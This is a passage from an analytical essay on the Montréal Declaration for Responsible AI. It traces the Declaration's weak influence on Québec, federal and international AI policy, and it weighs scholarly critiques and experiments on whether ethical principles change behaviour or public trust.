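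The two texts sometimes use the same word in different senses. Autonomy in the Declaration is people's control over their own lives. In the province's statement, the principle of autonomy and human supervision mainly concerns the autonomy of machines, such as AI agents, and the need for a human who can stop them. The two texts nearly conflict on responsibility. Under the province's statement, public bodies remain "entièrement responsables" (entirely responsible) for the decisions and effects of their systems, even autonomous ones. The agency with the unreliable benefits tool could try to avoid blame under sub-principle 9.5 of the Declaration, but the province's statement would hold it responsible for every error.

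The statement is also more practical, because each principle comes with an example of how a public body can demonstrate compliance, such as a written opinion from its information-security officer or an assessment of environmental effects. Under the principle on digital sovereignty, a newer concern, public bodies should reduce their dependence on foreign suppliers and favour Québec or other Canadian ones where possible.

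Raso reports that the chief scientist's office promoted the Declaration and relied on it. In November 2025, however, the Scientifique en chef du Québec (2025) published a guide with six questions for public office holders to ask before using generative AI, and based them on the province's statement. The first question is whether the use is authorised. Using the statement was sensible because these readers must obey it, but the choice also suggests that binding rules tend to displace a voluntary text even among its supporters.

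Provincial policy in 2026 continues in the same direction. Gouvernement du Québec's *Synthèse des mesures clés 2024-2026* includes mandatory disclosure of AI use in public services and work towards a legal framework for AI. Gouvernement du Québec's *Mesures applicables lors de l'utilisation de l'intelligence artificielle générative* adds rules for generative AI to the December 2025 statement. Public bodies must also declare their AI projects to the ministry. Ministère de la Cybersécurité et du Numérique's *Le gouvernement du Québec en action pour une administration publique accessible* (2024) presents this obligation as a response to the innovation council's report. Participants in the 2018 workshops wanted legal provisions, and public bodies now have some, but their immediate source was the innovation council's report.

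### Ottawa

The Declaration's federal links are weaker. Dilhac appeared before the House of Commons ethics committee in May 2019, which put the Declaration on the parliamentary record. But a committee does not adopt a witness's text by hearing him, so this counts as a link through people.

The main federal rules on the subject are in the Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which requires departments to assess the effects of algorithms that help make administrative decisions. It took effect in April 2019, a month before Dilhac testified, so his testimony can't have shaped the first version. Raso treats the directive as state regulation and the Declaration as self-regulation. Raso also observes that some governments have written statements similar in structure and rhetoric to those of the responsible AI movement, such as a federal page on responsible AI use. Many other texts could account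 for that similarity, so it doesn't show that the Declaration influenced the page.

The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act would have gone further by regulating private companies. The government introduced it in 2022 as part of Bill C-27, but it died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Its general aims overlapped with the Declaration's, as those of almost any AI law would. Dilhac had hoped the principles would guide legislation, and the bill was the most obvious federal opportunity for them to do so.

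The Canadian government's current AI plan is the *Stratégie nationale d'intelligence artificielle du Canada*. Evan Solomon, the AI minister, introduces it under the slogan "AI for all" and writes that Canadians want AI to be safe, reliable and sovereign. The slogan resembles the Declaration's aim that everyone should benefit from the digital transition, but the phrase is so common that it is weak evidence that the strategy drew on the Declaration. The emphasis on sovereignty is closer to Québec's 2025 statement.

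### Abroad

The clearest foreign citation is of the November 2017 draft, not the final text. AI4People, a European expert group with the philosopher Luciano Floridi as chair of its scientific committee, published an ethical framework in November 2018. It condensed six existing sets of principles, including the Montréal draft, into five principles. The draft's contribution is hard to isolate because autonomy and justice, which appear in both texts, are also two of the four classic principles of bioethics, on which AI4People openly drew.

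In May 2019 the OECD adopted five AI principles, covering inclusive growth and well-being, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, robustness, and accountability. Québec's 2021 strategy describes them alongside the Declaration. The two texts are similar, but this does not show that one drew on the other. Université Laval's *Une entente de collaboration historique* (2019) reports that the university signed a scientific agreement with the OECD in June 2019, with Quirion and the head of the new observatory present. This link between the people involved came too late to have shaped the OECD principles.

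Canada and France proposed the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence in 2018. The Government of Canada's May 2019 draft, *Declaration of the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence*, resembles the Montréal Declaration more closely than most documents do, but the resemblance does not show that the draft drew on it. Both have ten items, a common number for lists of principles. The draft also warns that its items may be in tension with one another and should be "read and interpreted together", much like the Montréal Declaration's reading rules. However, it does not name the Montréal Declaration, and its items include economic growth, the free market and international scientific collaboration, which are not among the Montréal Declaration's headings.

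According to a cabinet paper (Gouvernement du Québec, 2021), the Québec government had worked with Ottawa since September 2018, three months before the Declaration's launch, to create an international organisation for AI ethics in Montréal. By then, the workshops had already made the city a centre for such debates. The planned organisation became the Global Partnership on AI, which fourteen countries and the European Union founded in June 2020. In their joint statement (Partenariat mondial sur l'intelligence artificielle, 2020), the founders committed to developing AI in line with the OECD recommendation.

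UNESCO adopted its recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021. Like the Declaration, the recommendation emphasizes environmental sustainability and diversity, which many company statements neglect. The similar wording alone doesn't show that UNESCO drew on the Declaration, because the shared headings could have come from other similar documents published in the three years between the two.

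Anyone counting international citations could confuse the Montréal Declaration with another declaration on AI, which the G7 innovation ministers produced when they met in Montréal in 2018. A Gouvernement du Canada (2018) document refers to the ministers' declaration, and a search for a "Montréal declaration" on AI will find both.

### An unrevised text with few readers in universities

The drafters meant the Declaration to remain open to revision as knowledge and technology changed, but it seems not to have been substantively revised. Université de Montréal's *Déclaration de Montréal pour un développement responsable de l'intelligence artificielle* (2023), a later upload of the French text, keeps the three aims of 2018. The English version of Obvia's guide, from October 2025, still has the ten original principles and links to a 2019 copy of the Declaration.

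Québec, by contrast, replaced its statement after about eighteen months, and the draft for the international panel called for a review within three years. The Declaration is now eight years old and predates the spread of chatbots and AI agents. A revision could also easily have fixed the glossary's 51% threshold for reliability. But the Declaration is a university project, so no minister can order a new edition, and reopening the text might have required reopening the consultation, which would have been slow and expensive.

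Scholars have also paid the Declaration little attention. Reviewing the published articles on it for the 2024 study, Raso found five from the humanities and social sciences, one from computer science and none by legal scholars. Two that Raso cites, by Thierry Ménissier and Armand Ngaketcha, appeared in French. Six articles in about five years is very few for a document that Raso calls a touchstone for advocates of responsible AI in Montréal and beyond. The absence of legal scholars is especially surprising because the Declaration was meant to guide legislation.

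The count covers articles about the Declaration, and many more works mention it in passing. One of these, *Co-Producing AI* (2025), came from the institutions that produced the Declaration. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, all at the Université de Montréal and some also at Mila, place the Declaration among guidance texts that remain "largely aspirational" and leave responsibility with experts and organisations instead of the people affected. They held four workshops with twenty participants, all from professional backgrounds such as research, industry and advocacy. From these they developed a proposal to involve citizens at every stage of an AI system's life, from defining the problem to maintenance. The Declaration's organisers had invited the public to discuss principles, whereas Mushkani and colleagues want communities to have a veto over particular systems. One workshop participant said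 monthly meetings would be possible only if the budget covered childcare and travel.

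## What critics and experiments say about ethical principles

The fullest criticism of the Declaration comes from sociology and law and concerns the whole exercise more than any single principle. Roberge, Senneville and Morin (2020) argue in *How to translate artificial intelligence?* that the Declaration let its promoters set the terms of the debate on ethical AI "while avoiding substantive commitment".

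Roberge and colleagues take their method from the sociologist Michel Callon, who used the word "translation" for a way of gaining influence. A group defines a problem so that its own work becomes indispensable, persuades others to accept the roles that this definition gives them, and ends up speaking on their behalf. In Montréal, the organisers defined the problem as how to develop AI responsibly. The citizens' role was to comment on scenarios, and the experts then spoke for them. Roberge and colleagues compare this with Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 testimony to the US Congress, in which he presented machine learning as the answer to Facebook's problems, and with the debate on "killer robots". According to Raso's summary, they conclude that the Declaration mentions dangers mainly to show awareness of them, so that criticism is "more or less neutralized, if not recycled".

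This is an interpretation of public language in three chosen cases, and it does not measure whether critics fell silent. It is also hard to see what text could escape the charge, since a declaration looks evasive if it leaves out an objection and has absorbed the objection if it includes it. A fairer test is whether the text rules out anything that powerful companies want to do. Sub-principle 3.6 does, because it says that access to digital services must not depend on people giving up control of their personal data, and many free online services work that way. The content is therefore substantive in places, but the commitment is much weaker, because a company can sign and carry on as before without losing anything.

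Roberge and colleagues also object that the sub-principles are too broad to address AI specifically. That is true of 1.1, on improving living and working conditions, which could equally be a rule for employers or power companies, but not of 5.9, on telling users whether they are talking to a chatbot. A third objection, that the text avoids the question of whether some surveillance technologies should be illegal, is mostly right. Sub-principle 2.2 prohibits oppressive surveillance that imposes a lifestyle, but the Declaration does not name a technology that nobody should use. Raso points out that San Francisco, Oakland and Somerville have banned police use of facial recognition.

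One of the three sociologists, Senneville-Robert, returned to the subject in a master's thesis, *Reconfiguration des liens de collaboration entre acteurs industriels et universitaires* (2021), based on interviews with twelve people from the AI sectors of Montréal and Toronto. One of them, an AI professor who had attended a workshop, called it a "validation démagogique" (demagogic validation) of something already in place. The professor said that if organisers ask whether it is good for robots to kill people, everyone will answer no. The professor would have preferred to discuss companies that were already selling personal data, and complained of hearing about events fifty years away. This is one participant's impression of one session, and the published scenarios were set only seven years ahead. But the point about easy questions is a good one, because agreement on a question that nobody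 disputes adds little legitimacy to the answer.

The thesis also cites Joëlle Gélinas, a researcher at the Montréal institute IRIS, who says the Declaration offers grand principles without specific constraints. Gélinas and two colleagues argued that the city's reputation for ethics works as a "seal" that helps local firms compete, without guaranteeing any benefit to the taxpayers who funded them. Senneville-Robert concludes more cautiously that the promoters were probably sincere and that the Declaration also helped Montréal compete. An official strategy for Québec's AI sector had already recommended expertise in responsible AI in May 2018, partly for competitiveness.

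Martin (2021), in *L'éthique de l'intelligence artificielle, ou la misère de la philosophie 2.0*, goes further and argues that AI ethics in general is a discourse that makes the technology acceptable. On this view, ethicists arrive after the important decisions, treat progress as inevitable and adjust its details without examining the capitalist society that drives it. The Declaration is a partial exception, since 6.2 says AI development should help eliminate domination based on power, wealth or knowledge, and 6.7 supports algorithms held in common. But it does not propose changing who owns AI companies. Whether that is a fault depends on one's view of capitalism, and a reader who thinks regulated markets can serve the public will find little reason in Martin's argument to reject ethical principles.

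### Raso's two distinctions

Raso's 2024 article argues that the Declaration rests on two false distinctions, one between artificial and natural intelligence and the other between future harms and past and present ones.

The preamble to the Montréal Declaration describes machines performing complex tasks "of which natural intelligence alone was thought capable", such as processing large quantities of information. Raso replies that no human being ever did this alone. Before computers, for example, a census needed clerks, forms, filing cabinets and a government office. Modern AI likewise depends on people to design it and to collect and label its data. A text that contrasts the machine with the individual will therefore misrepresent how a public agency reaches a decision.

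This is too strong as a reading of the whole document. Sub-principle 4.2 calls for systems that collaborate with humans, and 6.4 requires acceptable working conditions at every stage, from mining raw materials to processing data, so the drafters had clearly considered the people involved in AI systems. Raso partly concedes this, observing that the provisions on public deliberation imply a system with many actors.

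The criticism does hold for the definition of an AIS, which covers only the computing system. The agency that sorts benefit claims with software has old mistakes in its database, a target for rejections set by its managers, and caseworkers who get three minutes per file. Under 5.2, the agency must tell a rejected claimant the main factors behind the decision "made by" the AIS. It could list income, address and household size but omit the rejection target and the three-minute limit. The caseworker's click would seem to meet the requirement in 9.2 that a human make the final decision, although 9.2 also requires that decision to be free and informed. Dilhac told the committee that reliability belongs to the whole system, so at least one drafter thought as Raso does, but the definition does not reflect that view.

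The second distinction Raso finds is between the future and everything before it. He bases this on the title, where "development" suggests that AI has yet to arrive, and on the treatment of harms as possibilities. The wording gives this reading little support. The preamble calls rule by algorithm an "old pipe dream" and states that intelligent machines "can" restrict choices and worsen inequality, which describes a capacity they may already be exercising. Under 6.1, AIS must not "create, reinforce, or reproduce discrimination", and "reproduce" implies that discrimination already exists.

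Most of the Declaration's safeguards apply before a system is in use. Sub-principle 6.1 concerns design and training, and 8.3 requires tests before a product reaches the market. For systems already running, 5.4 requires reports of errors to the authorities and the people affected, and 5.7 requires that people can always verify what a system is doing. No sub-principle requires anyone to withdraw a harmful system or compensate its victims. The Declaration discusses no real cases, although Raso cites a good deal of research on wrongful debts, biased face recognition and automated child-welfare decisions.

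Raso's most serious charge is that hierarchies of race, gender and immigration status "appear perfectly acceptable" under the declaration, because sub-principle 6.2 opposes domination based on "power, wealth, or knowledge". This is wrong, because 6.1 prohibits discrimination based on social, sexual, ethnic, cultural or religious differences, "among other things". Immigration status isn't listed, but "among other things" leaves room for it. Still, 6.2 requires developers to help eliminate domination based on wealth, whereas 6.1 requires them only to avoid adding to ethnic discrimination or repeating it. This difference is probably small in practice, since ethnic hierarchies are usually also differences of power, which 6.2 covers.

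The reference to "all sentient beings" also worries Raso, who connects it with eugenics and with movements such as longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future. On this reading, the Declaration could allow people to divide a population into the sentient and the non-sentient. But moral philosophers usually use the phrase to include animals, and it takes nothing away from humans, whom the other principles protect as persons. Raso makes a better point by asking whose superior well-being can justify ill-being under 1.4, which refers only to "us". A fraud detector that saves taxpayers money but frightens thousands of honest claimants might satisfy 1.4. The equity principle would count against it, but the text should have required that the people harmed also receive the benefit, or at least that they agree.

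Raso also says the drafters seem unaware that algorithmic tools can help to punish or annihilate whole categories of people. Sub-principle 9.3, which reserves the decision to kill for human beings, is a weak answer to this concern. Raso cites the use of data tools to locate and round up Jews in Nazi-occupied Amsterdam, where human beings made every decision to kill, so such a rule would not have protected the victims. The ban on discrimination in 6.1 is more relevant, but it covers only how people design and train a system, so it might not cover a tool built for an innocent purpose and later turned against a group. To object to that use, a critic would have to rely on the equity principle's general sentence, which asks that the use of AIS contribute to a just society.

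### Who has to act

Much of what still holds in Raso's critique concerns who is responsible for carrying out the principles. *Ethics dumping in artificial intelligence*, by Bélisle-Pipon and Victor, makes the same complaint about guidelines in general. "Ethics dumping" originally meant moving dubious research to countries with weaker oversight. The paper extends the term to guidelines so vague that the people at the end of the chain must work out what to do. Its example is the White House's 2022 *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, under which "designers, developers, and deployers" should notify people about automated systems. The *Blueprint* does not specify which of the three must send the notice, so each can leave it to the others.

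The Declaration has the same gap. Under 5.8, anyone using a service should know whether an artificial intelligence system made a decision about them. If a bank buys a credit-scoring tool from one company, which built it on another company's model, any of the three could tell the customer, and 5.8 does not specify which one should. The bank is the obvious candidate because it deals with the customer, but it may not know enough to explain the tool's role in the decision, and the supplier has no stated duty to help.

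Bretel asked about ten signatories how they put responsibility into effect, and their answers had little in common. One wanted the user and the supplier to share it. A software company whose product could end up in cars or medical robots accepted only a small share. Another, which would hold designers answerable for every consequence, also reported that its engineers delegate responsibility to an ethicist. Others spoke of giving each member of an organisation one vote, or of teaching young people the golden rule. Bretel found that many signatories treated responsibility as a synonym for ethics, and that some had signed after harassment, bereavement or identity theft, with only a distant connection to computing.

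So few volunteers can't represent all the signatories, but they show that organisations can sign the same principle and understand it in ways that would lead to different conduct. Bretel, whose supervisors included Dilhac, nevertheless saw no need to update the Declaration's concepts and recommended a more precise definition of responsibility. Such a definition may resolve the differences in meaning, but it would not by itself establish whether the bank or one of its suppliers must write to the customer.

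The first half of Raso's remedy is a clear improvement on asking everyone to be responsible. It treats an AI system as infrastructure, meaning a set of tools, databases, workers and institutions with unequal power, and gives each actor duties that fit its position. Raso suggests training for front-line staff, "datasheets" that describe the data behind a tool, and audits throughout a system's life. In the benefits case, the supplier would document the data, the agency would publish its targets and give caseworkers time to disagree with the software, and an auditor would check the results against the law.

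The other half of the remedy is "agonistic" drafting, which means inviting opponents to contest the text. Raso wants scholars from fields critical of technology to take part and drafters to study past failures before writing new rules, a proposal that follows from the objection to Montréal's consultation record. Agonistic drafting would probably have exposed the problem with 1.4, because a welfare claimant would have asked whose well-being counts. It might also have produced fewer than ten agreed principles. That is a real drawback for a statement that many people are meant to sign, but matters less if the purpose is to prepare legislation, where the disagreements will return anyway.

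### The same principles almost everywhere

Vagueness would matter less if every organisation understood the common principles in the same way. In *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) reviewed 200 guidelines from 37 countries. The documents came mainly from two existing inventories and were written in, or translated into, five languages. The team coded each one by hand for its principles, type and legal force, and one person then reviewed all the results. The team found at least 17 recurring principles. Only a small minority of the documents proposed legally binding rules, so the Declaration is typical in having no penalties.

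Corrêa and colleagues also summarise earlier reviews, which show that most of the Declaration's themes are common. Jobin and colleagues examined 84 documents, including the Declaration, and found transparency in 86%, justice in 81%, responsibility in 71% and privacy in 56%. Solidarity and sustainability were less common but were still among the eleven recurring principles. Dilhac therefore exaggerated when he told Parliament, in testimony reproduced on openparliament.ca, that other documents do not include solidarity, though it is one of the Declaration's less usual features.

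The Declaration does better on subjects that other guidelines neglect. Hagendorff reviewed 21 documents and criticised them for paying too little attention to labour rights, military AI, disinformation and research with harmful uses. The Declaration has a sub-principle on each (6.4, 9.3, 2.5 and 8.1, respectively). Hagendorff also found too little on how to apply principles technically, and the Declaration does no better than the others in this respect.

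Documents can also share a heading but support opposite policies. Fjeld and colleagues found privacy in 97% of 36 documents. Yet a 2018 Chinese white paper on AI standards accepted gathering information beyond what people had consented to, while an Indian strategy paper called for the public to learn enough to give effective consent. Both count as support for privacy. High percentages therefore show that organisations agree on which words belong in a set of AI principles, but not that they agree on what to do.

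### Why principles work better in medicine

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), the philosopher of technology Brent Mittelstadt argues that agreement on ethical principles may achieve little. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, which he argues work in medicine because of four conditions that AI development lacks.

Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and have a duty to put patients' interests first, whereas AI developers usually owe their first loyalty to an employer, whose interests may conflict with those of users. Doctors also learn what good conduct means from their profession's long history, while AI developers come from many fields and belong to no single profession. Hospitals have tested ways of turning principles into decisions, such as ethics committees and reviews of difficult cases. A doctor who behaves badly can be sued or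 lose the right to practise, but few comparable sanctions exist for someone who builds a harmful model.

Dilhac compares the Montréal Declaration with the Declaration of Helsinki, on medical research. One possible reply, then, is that if Helsinki succeeded without legal force, perhaps Montréal could too. Ménissier (2019) similarly suggests in *Quelle éthique pour l'IA ?* that doctors, who have a head start on computer scientists, could advise them, because people who build AI will increasingly have to justify its rules to users.

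The history of the Declaration of Helsinki supports only part of this argument. The World Medical Association adopted it in 1964 as guidance for doctors. The 1975 revision called for an independent committee to examine research plans and for journals to reject reports of experiments that broke the principles. Journals and research institutions adopted such requirements, and many countries wrote ethical review into law. The declaration remained non-binding, but because of these requirements, a researcher who ignored it could fail to get a study approved or published.

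The Montréal Declaration could acquire force in the same way, for example if a public purchaser or a research funder, such as its co-sponsor the Fonds de recherche du Québec, required compliance with particular sub-principles. But the requirement would have to be specific enough for a committee to check, so vagueness would again be a problem. A reviewer can tell from the file whether participants gave informed consent, but not whether a system permits the growth of well-being.

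Mittelstadt's argument is also incomplete, because professionals outside AI development use AI too. Québec's orders of notaries and physiotherapists have signed the Declaration, and professional orders can discipline their members. If a physiotherapist follows a bad recommendation from software, the patient can already complain to the order. Raso argues more generally that broad principles work for lawyers and engineers because licences, complaints and penalties support those principles. Accountability is weakest where no regulated profession stands between the developer and the person affected, as with a social media feed or a chatbot for the public.

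### Two experiments

Experiments can test whether people behave differently after reading a set of principles. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) asked 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers to respond to 11 short descriptions of ethical problems at work. The researchers told some participants to consider the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, the field's largest professional society. They compared these participants' answers with those of a control group and observed no effect from the code.

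The result has limits. If 105 professionals divide evenly into two groups and each group splits about half and half on a yes-or-no question, the standard error of the difference between the groups is √(2 × 0.25 / 52.5), or about 10 percentage points, so only a difference of roughly 20 points would clearly stand out. Combining several questions helps, but a small effect could still go undetected. Participants may also have already known what the code would recommend. And the experiment tested one brief encounter with a text, while a team that works through Obvia's 41 questions on its own product has to write down its answers and discuss them. That might work better, but it is uncertain.

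According to the Declaration's preamble, its principles "lay the foundation for cultivating social trust" in AI systems. *Do citizens trust trustworthy artificial intelligence?* (Kleizen, Van Dooren and colleagues, 2023) reports two online survey experiments in which members of the public received information about six kinds of ethical measures in government AI projects: compliance with the law, ethics built into the design, limits on data collection, human involvement in decisions, protection against discrimination, and technical robustness. The information had little or no effect on people's trust, how trustworthy they thought the project was, or their support for it. Their existing trust in government, trust in AI and worries about privacy were much better predictors.

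Neither experiment used the Declaration, and the second tested the effect of telling people about safeguards rather than involving them in writing them, so Dilhac's claim that trust requires public involvement remains untested. The finding does count against the hope that announcing good principles will reassure people who distrust the institution announcing them. Their reaction may be reasonable, since someone whom a government computer system wrongly flagged as owing money has good reason to ignore a leaflet about robustness and would learn more from seeing the agency correct its mistakes.
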